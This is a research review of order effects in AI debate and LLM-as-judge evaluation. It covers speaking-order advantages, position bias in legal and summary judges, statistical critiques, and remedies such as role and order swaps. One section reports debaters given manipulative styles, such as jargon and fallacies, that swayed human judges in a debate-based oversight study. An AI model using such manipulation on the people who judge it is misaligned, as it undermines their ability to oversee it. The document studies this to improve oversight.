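Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, counted the second debater's wins. They used 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated each other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. In the sequential format, each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for 290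 debates per pair.

If speaking order made no difference, the second debater should have won about 145 of the 290 debates. Roughly 163 wins, or 56%, would be statistically significant. The second debater won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings. The exception was the most one-sided pairing, GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-o3 won 76% of those debates, so speaking order could change fewer of the results.

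However, the debater that opened had also chosen its side. Before each debate, the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with the opener's, then asked the opener which side it wanted to defend. Openers often chose the side the described judge would like, but the real judge had no such persona and had instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Openers may therefore have lost because they chose the weaker side for the judge they actually faced.

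The side a debater defended mattered a great deal. Across the 12 sequential debates on each question, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer 85.9% of the time on average. Suppose it had a preferred side on every question and chose that side in 86% of debates, regardless of speaking order. If openers defended the other side in 60% of debates, the second debater would win

$$0.60 \times 0.86 + 0.40 \times 0.14 \approx 0.57$$

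or 57% of the time. That would be a significant result with 290 debates, even though speaking order had no effect.

Carro and colleagues argue that having each model open once rules out order effects, but this works only when the two models choose opposite sides, so that each side also opens once. When both models choose the same side, that side opens both debates. Counting only the questions where the models chose opposite sides would give a much cleaner test.

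The same models also held simultaneous debates on these questions, and the judge read the speeches in both orders. GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first and second in both formats, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash swapped third and fourth place. It would be more informative to know whether the debater shown second also won more often in the simultaneous debates. If so, the way the judge weights speeches by position would explain at least part of the advantage. Otherwise, the extra rebuttal, the last word or the choice of sides would be a better explanation.

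*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by several of the same researchers, cites this result as the reason for avoiding sequential turns. That experiment used simultaneous turns and showed the arguments in both orders.

### The same legal arguments in reverse order

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested position weighting without rebuttals. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Language models wrote one argument for each party. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and both arguments, and named the party that should win. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, many of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

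For the order test, the researchers used cases in which GPT-4o had written one party's argument and GPT-5.1 the other's. This pairing had the largest difference in persuasiveness, so order should have been least likely to decide the outcome. They then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments without changing the arguments. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge. The table shows eight of the 20 set-ups.

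| Judge | Winner changed | Verdicts for the party shown first | Most common verdict when given no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | 21.6% | 40.9% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24.1% | 56.9% | 88% |
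| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 31.0% | 57.8% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was no more likely to reach the same verdict twice than a judge that tossed a coin, which would change the winner half the time.

Some verdicts would change even without reversing the order, because models don't always give the same answer twice. As a control, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments and recorded how often it gave its most common verdict, which ranged from 71% to 97% of the time. They concluded that in almost all set-ups, reversing the order caused substantially more variation than the models' ordinary inconsistency.

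That conclusion is too strong for some judges. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability $c$, two independent runs disagree with probability

$$2c(1-c)$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with $c$ = 0.92, ordinary instability could change about 15% of winners, more than the 11% that changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with $c$ = 0.97, it could change only 6%, compared with the 18% that changed. The 15% and 6% are upper limits, because disagreement is rarer if the unstable verdicts come from just a few cases. Instability could account for all the changes in five of the 20 set-ups. Arguments might also make verdicts more or less stable, so the best control would be to run the same prompt twice in the same order.

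The direction of the changes is also informative. Instability alone should favor the party shown first about as often as the one shown second. The reported p-values show a significant preference in seven set-ups, with five favoring the second party and two the first. (The text counts an eighth, with a p-value of 0.74.)

Those tests hide some preferences because they include cases where order made no difference. The reported percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, changed the winner when the order changed in 21 of 116 cases. In 18 of those 21, it chose whichever party came second. The reported p-value is 0.057, but 21 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 0.15% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13 changes split almost evenly, with eight for the first party and five for the second.

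The same calculation shows a clear lean towards the second party in all four Claude set-ups and towards the first in both Qwen3-8B set-ups. The arguments stayed the same, so the lean must come from position weighting. Its direction differed between model judges even though they worked on identical cases.

### Human judges and four detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one debate between two models about who committed the crime in a detective story. The participants hadn't read the story. Each side first presented facts that favored its case, then argued that its suspect was guilty, then rebutted the other side. Participants then chose the side they thought had named the real culprit.

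The judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In most debates, the researchers also gave one side a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon or logical fallacies. In the four debates without one, the judges were right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

The manipulation moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In the manipulated debates, participants chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a manipulative style, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. On average, the first speaker won 58% of the time, and this lead of 8 points over an even split was about as large as the effect of the manipulation. In one of the four styles, a debater kept returning to a fact from its opening speech. This style moved verdicts by an estimated 9.2 points, but the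 estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The design makes it hard to attribute the first speaker's lead to speaking order. There were only four stories, and the correct side spoke first in every version of two of them and second in every version of the other two. The gap between 63% and 41% could therefore partly reflect differences between the two pairs of stories.

| Story | Correct side spoke | Accuracy of participants who explained their choice |
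|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% |

The paper reports p < 0.001 for the effect of order, but that calculation treats the 369 participants as independent evidence. The experiment used only four stories. Having many participants helps measure precisely how hard those stories are, but it doesn't make up for having so few stories. If order had no effect and the researchers had picked at random the two stories in which the correct side spoke first, they would have had a one-in-six chance of picking the two with the highest accuracy, because there are six ways to choose two stories out of four.

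The stories also differed in the evidence people used. In the necklace story, the clues included marks left in a carpet by high heels. Of the readers who relied mainly on physical evidence like this, 85% identified the culprit, compared with 25% of the others. Across all four stories, 56 participants gave physical evidence as their main reason, but only three of them had read one of the two stories in which the correct side spoke second. Those two stories may have been harder, or the correct side may have drawn attention to physical evidence in the other two by speaking first. The design can't separate these explanations.

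The researchers could have solved the problem by swapping the two sides' speeches within each stage and showing the reversed debate to half of each story's readers. This would have been easy because the models wrote their opening arguments independently, and each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opponent's claim instead of the opponent's actual words. For the same reason, the second speaker had no extra rebuttal, so the human preference for the first speaker doesn't conflict with the theorem on speaking last.

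### People and models on the same debates

The researchers also had six language models judge all 68 debates, to check that the manipulations worked. People chose the first speaker in 61% of their verdicts and the models in 40%, a difference that appears in every story.

| Story | People who chose the first speaker | Model verdicts for the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | 72% | 51% |
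| The diamond necklace | 66% | 34% |
| The missing briefcase | 71% | 44% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | 49% | 29% |

(The figures for people in each story again cover only those who explained their choice.)

This comparison is better evidence than either group's results alone, because if the first speaker happened to have the stronger case in a story, that should have raised both percentages. But people and models may interpret evidence differently for reasons unrelated to order. If such differences were equally likely to favor either speaker, they would favor the first speaker in all four stories, or the second in all four, one time in eight.

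The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of the models towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This selection shouldn't favor either speaking position, because each side used the manipulative style equally often. The pattern is similar in the four unmanipulated debates, where people chose the first speaker 71% of the time and the models chose the second in 15 of 24 verdicts.

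The models also differed. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the second speaker in 76% of debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 74%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 65% and GPT-5.4 in 63%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 40%. Claude models leaned towards the second position in both the legal cases and the detective debates, and Igoe and colleagues also found recency in Claude Opus 5. The only judge in Carro and colleagues' debates was a Claude model too, so their result may partly reflect a tendency of Claude judges, and a Gemini judge might not have reproduced it.

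### Why people and models might differ

The extra rebuttal can't be the whole reason that some model judges favor the second side, because it was available only in the sequential debates on subjective questions, and Claude judges also leaned towards the second side in the legal cases and the detective debates. Length doesn't obviously explain the preference either. Judging by the minimum viewing times, the detective debates were about 610 to 830 words long, compared with roughly 1,200 for the debates on subjective questions. More importantly, people and models read detective debates of the same length and still favored different speakers.

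Length could still favor the first speaker if people's attention faded as they read, as in Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. The participants could reopen earlier speeches, but may not have.

The first speaker in the detective debates also introduced the case to readers who knew nothing about it, which may have shaped how people understood everything that followed. In the legal experiment, neither party had this opportunity because the judge read a summary of the facts before either argument. Adding a neutral summary to the detective debates would test whether introducing the case matters. If it does, people must be more sensitive to this than the models, which read the same openings.

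The timing of the verdict may also affect which speaker is favored. All three experiments asked for a verdict only at the end, so differences in timing can't explain why their results differ, but people and models may respond differently to the same timing, as Cekinmez and colleagues found. Participants in the detective experiment might have favored the second speaker if they had rated the suspects after every speech, as people did in Barnett's experiment. However, timing alone doesn't determine which speaker is favored, since Bessis and colleagues found a recency effect in people who gave a single rating at the end.

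An early verdict can also affect model judges in opposite ways. In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the party it had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, switched in 11% of cases when it saw this argument in a fresh prompt and in 55% when its earlier verdict was still in the conversation. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning switched less often with its earlier verdict in the conversation, in 11% of cases compared with 17% in a fresh prompt. Asking for a verdict partway through a debate could therefore make later arguments more persuasive to one judge and less persuasive to another. These tests used an argument for only one party, so a full debate might produce different results.

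### What order swaps and reruns can test

Experimenters can swap the order of the arguments when each side writes a single argument independently. They can usually do the same in simultaneous debates by swapping the two speeches within each round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker may refer to what the first speaker has just said, so testing speaking order requires rerunning the debate with new speeches.

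| Test | What stays the same | What could explain a change in the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Show a finished simultaneous debate in both orders | Every speech | Position weighting |
| Rerun a sequential debate with the other debater opening, and keep each debater's side | Debaters and their sides | Position weighting, the extra rebuttal or the last word |
| Rerun a sequential debate with the same side opening, but a different model defending it | Question and opening side | Differences in the models' skill, but not the effect of speaking order |

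Randomness could also change the winner in any of these tests, so each needs repeated runs. The last row describes what happened in debates on subjective questions when both models chose the same side.

Running simultaneous and sequential debates on the same questions would separate the judge's position weighting from the advantages of sequential turns. For example, the debater shown second might win 54% of simultaneous debates and 60% of sequential ones, with sides and speaking order balanced. If the effects add up, position weighting accounts for 4 points of the second speaker's 10-point advantage, and the extra rebuttal and the last word account for the other 6.

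Win rates still wouldn't show whether rebutting the opening speech left the second speaker too few words for its own case. A debater with a 200-word limit that uses half of it on rebuttal has only 100 words left to develop its own case. Carro and colleagues had a GPT-5 model compare speeches for relevance, clarity, use of evidence and how much they attacked the opponent, but they grouped the speeches by whether the debater believed its position. Grouping them by speaking order and counting the new arguments in each would show whether the second speaker won by making a better case of its own or by using more of its words to attack the opponent's.

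## Trials of remedies: opposing reasons first, role swaps and averaging over orders

A remedy for crowding out may do nothing about position weighting, and vice versa. Showing a judge a list of objections to a launch in both orders won't add the main objection if the model left it out. If the judge tends to favor whichever case it reads last, a better list of objections won't change that.

Telling a late speaker to be less agreeable has shown some benefit, and so has penalizing premature confidence in training. Both change what models write. The remedies below are more general. Most come from researchers trying to improve accuracy or fairness, and few of the trials varied the order of arguments.

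### "Consider the opposite" in people

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their first experiment examined how people judge new evidence on a social issue, where they tend to accept findings that fit their view and find fault with the rest. Their second examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to look for signs that confirm it.

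The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The fairness instruction made the experimenter's wishes even more obvious, so a desire to please can't easily explain the difference.

Considering the opposite seems to help people both weigh evidence that someone else supplies and test an impression, which also determines what evidence they end up with. But Lord and colleagues didn't vary when people considered the opposite. Experiments that reversed the order in which people listed reasons are better evidence about order, because participants gave reasons for both sides.

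### When listing objections backfires

Asking for many objections can make a bias worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was predictable. Students read about a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won, and others that the Gurkhas had. The researchers asked some of the students to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second experiment, 79 students then estimated how likely the outcome would have seemed beforehand.

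| Condition | Average probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Not told who won | 48% |
| Told who won, no list | 58% |
| Told who won, asked for two thoughts | 54% |
| Told who won, asked for ten thoughts | 68% |

(Students who weren't told who won rated the chances of one side or the other.)

Students asked for ten thoughts came up with almost nine on average, yet they found the actual outcome more predictable than students who had listed nothing. They also rated the task much harder than students asked for two did. Sanna and colleagues think people take this difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. Asking for two thoughts didn't backfire, but the drop from 58% to 54% wasn't statistically significant.

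*Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation. Listing 12 alternatives for a football game or the 2000 US presidential election increased hindsight bias, but the trend reversed when participants attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge.

It isn't known whether language models draw any conclusion from how hard an objection was to find. Even if they don't, a quota could backfire by encouraging padding. If there are only three good objections to a launch, a model told to write ten will add seven weak ones, and a judge that reads all ten may decide that the case against the launch is weak. Researchers could test this by asking for three objections in some runs and ten in others, then showing the judge only the best three from each list. If padding was the problem, asking for ten should no longer backfire.

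### Both sides in a single prompt

The easiest way to get opposing arguments from a model is to ask for them. In *Let’s Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) told models to argue for and against each possible answer, then choose the answer with the strongest argument. A second version of the prompt also asked for the assumptions behind each argument. They compared both versions with a standard chain-of-thought prompt across all 81 combinations of nine models and nine datasets.

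They report that their method beat chain of thought in 47 of the 81 combinations, or 58%. But this counts a win whenever either of the method's two versions came out ahead, which should happen more than half the time even if all three prompts are equally good. If their scores were independent, the expected figure would be two-thirds. Each version alone won in only about half of the combinations.

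Both versions beat chain of thought for all nine models on a dataset about the quality of arguments, but chain of thought did better for eight of the nine on commonsense questions. Llama 3 70B and the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B have identical scores on the argument-quality dataset under every prompt, which looks like a copying error.

Bigger models also gained less. The average gain over chain of thought was about 3 points for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and about 1 point for the two largest. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that large models can argue convincingly for wrong options, which makes the right one harder to pick out. If so, the prompt may do little for today's models, which are far more capable than any of the nine tested.

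The prompt's instructions always put the case for an answer before the case against it, so this trial can't show whether order matters. Swapping the two instructions would test the effect of generating opposing reasons first, with almost no extra work.

### An advocate and a critic for every answer

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, split the work between several copies of GPT-3.5:

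1. For each candidate answer, one copy explains why that answer is correct, whether or not it would have chosen it.
2. A critic tries to persuade each of these advocates that its answer is wrong.
3. The advocate replies.
4. A judge reads all the exchanges and picks an answer.

The method scored higher than chain of thought and four other methods on all five sets of questions. On one commonsense test it got 79.3% right, compared with 74.7% for chain of thought and 77.3% for a majority vote over seven separate answers. That test had 300 questions, so the method got six more right than the majority vote.

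The researchers also removed the critic, so that the judge read only the opening case for each answer. Accuracy on two commonsense tests was then 76.3% and 75.0%, compared with 78.3% and 74.7% for plain chain of thought. Writing a case for every answer brought no clear benefit by itself. Accuracy improved when a critic attacked each case and the advocate had to defend it. The judge became less accurate when there were more wrong answers to defend and when the debate ran for more rounds.

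On true-or-false claims, more than 34% of the advocates for the false side abandoned it after one round of criticism, despite instructions to hold their position. About 24% of the advocates for the true side also abandoned theirs.

Each advocate writes its opening case without seeing the others, so one side's text can't influence another's at that stage. But Fang and colleagues didn't compare this with advocates who write in sequence, so we can't tell whether writing separately helped. The method takes ten prompts per question and about 24 times as many tokens as chain of thought.

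### Could the bias just change sides?

A model that starts with the case against a launch may end up biased against launching. In the gift-certificate experiments, first listing reasons to wait made even the more patient group more patient.

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, describe a related problem with the wording of questions. They asked models for evidence either for or against a claim, such as the claim that small doses of the flavor enhancer MSG are harmful, and the choice of wording substantially changed how accurate the answers were. On their account, asking for evidence against a claim pushes a model towards the truth when the claim is false and away from it when the claim is true.

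They argue that no fixed correction can suit every question. Their method finds a direction in the model's activations that separates the supporting and challenging versions of a question. It then runs the model with the activations pushed both ways along that direction, at several strengths, and combines the predictions using weights that depend on the question. They report that this reduced bias from the user's wording and matched or beat debate between copies of a model, with much less computation. The method changes what the model writes, but it does not address bias from the order of arguments.

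Whether it pays to challenge a first answer depends on how often that answer is right. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $g$ the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrects, and $h$ the share of right answers that it overturns. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,h$$

which is positive only if $p < g/(g+h)$. Suppose a challenge corrects 34% of wrong answers and overturns 24% of right ones, roughly the rates at which Fang and colleagues' advocates gave in. It then helps only if the model is right less than about 59% of the time to begin with. A model that starts at 80% would lose about 12 points. The real rates for a model challenging its own answer may be quite different, but the calculation suggests why such prompts could help weak models more than strong ones.

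### Forced balance when the evidence is lopsided

Requiring a case for both sides can also make a bad option look better than it is. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 commonsense questions, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. The arguments added no evidence and only described circumstances that would make an answer more or less plausible. For example, a dropped glass might bounce if it lands on a trampoline.

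People and 17 language models rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 to 5 after reading one argument, both or neither. The table compares ratings made with neither argument and with both, for the half of the questions from a general commonsense test.

| Raters | Correct answer, none → both | Wrong answer, none → both | Gap, none → both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.35 → 3.70 | 2.41 → 2.24 | 1.94 → 1.46 |
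| OpenAI models | 4.30 → 3.76 | 2.24 → 2.49 | 2.06 → 1.27 |
| Other models | 3.64 → 3.28 | 2.40 → 2.70 | 1.24 → 0.58 |

On average, the correct answer stayed ahead, but its lead shrank by a quarter for people, by nearly 40% for OpenAI's models and by more than half for the other models. Someone who already has good reason to favor one answer can therefore become less sure of it after reading one argument on each side.

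GPT-4o had written the arguments in advance, so this is evidence about how readers weigh arguments, not about which ones a model produces. Palta and colleagues varied which arguments the raters saw, not their order. In their printed example, the argument against an answer comes second. If the raters had just given more weight to whatever came last, the models' ratings of wrong answers should have fallen too, but they rose.

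A prompt that demands five reasons on each side has a similar drawback. The reader can't learn anything from the number of reasons, because the prompt fixed it. A judge that treats five against five as an even split will be wrong whenever one side has five good reasons and the other has one good reason and four poor ones. The judge needs to know that the prompt set the numbers, and to rate the strength of each reason.

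*Guided Reasoning* (Betz, 2024) describes a procedure for such ratings. A model first suggests several answers to a question and brainstorms the pros and cons of each. A second model arranges these in a map showing which claims support or undermine others. The first model then rates the claims at the ends of the branches, followed by the claims they support or undermine, and ignores anything it has already rated implausible. An objection to a launch that rests on an implausible sales forecast would carry little weight, wherever it appeared in the original list.

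This should reduce position weighting, but the model still brainstorms in a single sequence. In Betz's example, Bob needs a cheap, reliable car and is considering a Mercedes. The model lists three pros before any cons. Later the system classifies "Mercedes cars are expensive" as a reason to buy one, though it still advises against the purchase. Betz describes the procedure but doesn't test whether it improves answers.

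### Writing each side separately

The most direct way to prevent crowding out is to have a model write the case for the launch in one fresh context and the case against it in another, with the same instructions about length. Neither text can then influence the other. In a debate, simultaneous turns do the same within each round.

A model that already leans towards the launch may still write a better case for it. Position weighting also remains, because the judge has to read one case first. In Suttle and Lillis's legal experiment, different models wrote the two sides' arguments, and order still affected many judges' verdicts.

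Sides that write their cases separately also can't answer each other, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest that these replies may matter most. One solution is to add a second round in which each side replies to the other's opening case without seeing the other's reply. When a single model lists the reasons for both sides, a user could instead generate the list twice, with a different side first each time. Merging the lists and removing duplicates would recover objections that appear in only one of them.

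### What a role swap cancels

A role swap takes four steps:

1. Run the debate and record which side wins.
2. Start again from the question alone, with the debaters' roles exchanged, and let them write new speeches.
3. Repeat both versions several times.
4. Average the results for each side of the question, not for each debater.

Step 2 can mean swapping sides, speaking turns or both, and these give different results. Suppose two models, X and Y, debate the launch, and the case for launching would win 58% of debates with everything else balanced. X is the better debater, so that win rate rises by 6 percentage points when X argues for launching and falls by 6 when X argues against it. The win rate also rises by 10 points when the side for launching speaks second and falls by 10 when it speaks first.

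| Debate | Argues for the launch | Speaks first | Launch wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | 54% |
| 2 | Y | Y | 42% |
| 3 | X | Y | 74% |
| 4 | Y | X | 62% |

- Debates 1 and 2 exchange the debaters, but the side in favor opens both times. The average is 48%, so the stronger case appears to lose. X's skill has canceled out, but the effect of speaking order hasn't.
- Debates 1 and 3 keep each debater on the same side and exchange speaking turns. The average is 64%. Speaking order has canceled out, but X's skill hasn't.
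- In debates 1 and 4, the debaters exchange sides while X speaks first both times. The average is 58%, the true figure.

Two debates are therefore enough to remove both effects, if the debaters swap sides but keep their speaking turns. The percentages are based on the assumption that the effects are additive.

Anything that favors the same side in all four debates will remain after averaging. This includes the strength of the case, which the debate should measure. But if X and Y both lean towards the launch, that side may also gain in every debate, since models can be more persuasive when they believe their side, as in Carro and colleagues' debates. Averaging also can't add an objection that neither model raises.

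A role swap also averages over crowding out without preventing it, so each debate may still leave out arguments that a different order would have produced. The 58% average alone doesn't show the range from 42% to 74%, and Kovařík and Carey's theorem is some reason to treat a large gap between speaking orders as a warning about the debate itself.

### Swapping the order for summary judges

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used order swaps to test judges of news summaries. Four models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, each at about 10% of the article's length so that judges couldn't favor the longer summary. Four judge models compared 1,200 pairs of summaries, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often a judge that had to pick a winner changed its choice when the order was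 swapped.

| Judge | Article shown before the summaries | Article shown after the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favored the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 25.5%. Using the bias measured in one layout to correct results from the other would therefore make the bias worse. Swapping the order of the summaries avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing which position the judge prefers.

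The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap almost never formed a cycle, in which judges preferred one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But in some settings, fewer than one in six sets of three summaries had a stable winner for every pair.

### Letting the judge call a tie

When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to the basic prompt, judges' verdicts differed between the two orders more often in six of the eight settings. The option should help if judges fall back on position when two texts seem equally good, but judges now sometimes called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other, which explains part of the increase. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever used the option, yet with the article first, the share of pairs on which its verdicts differed rose from 53% to 70%.

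A longer procedure worked better. Judges wrote an analysis of the summaries, then compared them on four criteria, with "equal" allowed. Zarei and colleagues report that this cut disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to the same four-criterion comparison without the analysis or the "equal" option. That baseline was usually less consistent than simply asking for the better summary. Compared with the simple question, the full procedure reduced disagreement in seven of the eight settings and increased it in one, from 28% to 36%.

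It also produced few winners. Averaged across the four criteria, 51% to 67% of the comparisons in each setting ended in "equal" in both orders, and only 9% to 29% had the same winner in both. Ties may be the right result for summaries that say nearly the same thing. But much of the agreement came from fluency, where the two orders typically disagreed only 4% of the time, compared with 43% for informativeness, which requires judging the content. A judge of arguments would also have to assess content, so it might benefit less than the overall figures suggest.

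### Why averaging can leave accuracy unchanged

Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, so they measured consistency, not accuracy. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) measured accuracy in both orders. One of its tests used 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model had to identify which reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind, without seeing the original post.

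Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, got 17.8% right when the persuasive reply came first and 82.0% when it came second. In both orders, it picked the second reply about 82% of the time. Randomizing the order gives it an average accuracy of (17.8 + 82.0)/2 = 49.9%, about the same as guessing.

Asking for a verdict in both orders doesn't improve on this. Let $c$ be the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, $f$ the share where it picks the first reply both times, and $s$ the share where it picks the second both times. Its accuracy is $a_1 = c + f$ when the right reply comes first and $a_2 = c + s$ when it comes second. Pairs where the verdict flips are ties, and a coin toss settles half of them correctly:

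$$\text{accuracy} = c + \frac{f+s}{2} = \frac{(c+f)+(c+s)}{2} = \frac{a_1+a_2}{2}$$

Using both orders removes the bias towards the second position, because each reply benefits from it once. But accuracy is exactly the same as the average for a single random order, with twice as much computation.

The second verdict is still useful because it identifies the unstable cases. Gemini 2 scored 47.0% and 76.6% on the same pairs, an average of 61.8%. These figures imply that at least 30% of its verdicts flipped, and that it was right on at least 67% of the rest. A user could act on the stable verdicts and send the others to a person. This wouldn't help with Phi-4, because the same arithmetic implies that its stable verdicts were wrong about as often as they were right, excluding the roughly 7% of responses that weren't valid answers.

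Averaging over both orders can raise accuracy if the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. Suppose it gives the right reply a 40% chance when that reply comes first and 90% when it comes second. The two verdicts would cancel out, but the probabilities average 65%, so the right reply is chosen. This works when the judge's estimate depends partly on content and not only on position.

Order also matters much less when the answer is clear. When factual questions came with a passage that contained the answer, Phi-4 scored 92.3% in one order and 91.2% in the other. The question of whether to launch a product is more like those in the Reddit test, since nothing in the prompt settles it.

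### Looking for a preference behind a tie

When a verdict flips with the order, the judge may have no preference, or position may be hiding its preference. *Fragile Preferences* distinguishes these cases by repeating the question at a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random.

Suppose a model values option A at 5.0 and option B at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first always wins, so averaging the two orders gives a tie. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first option's value each time, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. The average is 62.5%, which shows the preference for B.

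The researchers tried this on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, using pairs of paint colors for a child's room in which the model didn't consistently prefer either color. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all four quality tiers, which gives 12 apparent ties. When the researchers asked 50 times in each order at temperature 1, one color came out significantly ahead in eight of the 12, so in those cases position had been overriding a preference rather than just breaking a tie.

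This method needs about 120 calls to reliably detect a 62.5% preference, and more to detect a weaker one. It also shows only what the model prefers, which may be wrong. With more than a few items, users would also have to sample from the possible orders.

### The remedies compared

The last column of the table shows the number of calls needed for one decision between two options, except where a trial used a fixed number. Each speech, case or verdict counts as one call.

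| Remedy | Effect addressed | Evidence | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-first generation | Crowding out | Reversed listing changed people's choices, but searches found no controlled trial on models | 1 |
| Arguments for and against each answer in one prompt | Missing arguments, but not their order | Each version beat chain of thought in about half of 81 combinations | 1 |
| An advocate and a critic for each answer | Missing arguments, and crowding out between opening cases | 4 to 5 points above chain of thought on commonsense questions, with no clear gain if the critic is removed | 10 in the trial by Fang and colleagues |
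| Separate generation of each side | Crowding out | Prevents it by design, but its effect on accuracy is untested | 3 |
| Role swap | Crowding out and position weighting, by averaging over them | Cancels skill and speaking order if debaters exchange sides and keep their turns | 14 for a three-round debate |
| Rating arguments one at a time | Position weighting | Betz describes a procedure but no trial | At least one per claim |
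| Order swap with two verdicts | Position weighting | Exposed flips in 24% to 53% of forced choices, but accuracy is the same as with a random order | 2 |
| Order swap with a written analysis and an "equal" option | Position weighting | Less disagreement than a simple forced choice in seven of eight settings, but few clear winners | More than 2 |
| Repeated sampling in both orders | Position weighting | Found a preference behind eight of 12 apparent ties | 100 in the trial |
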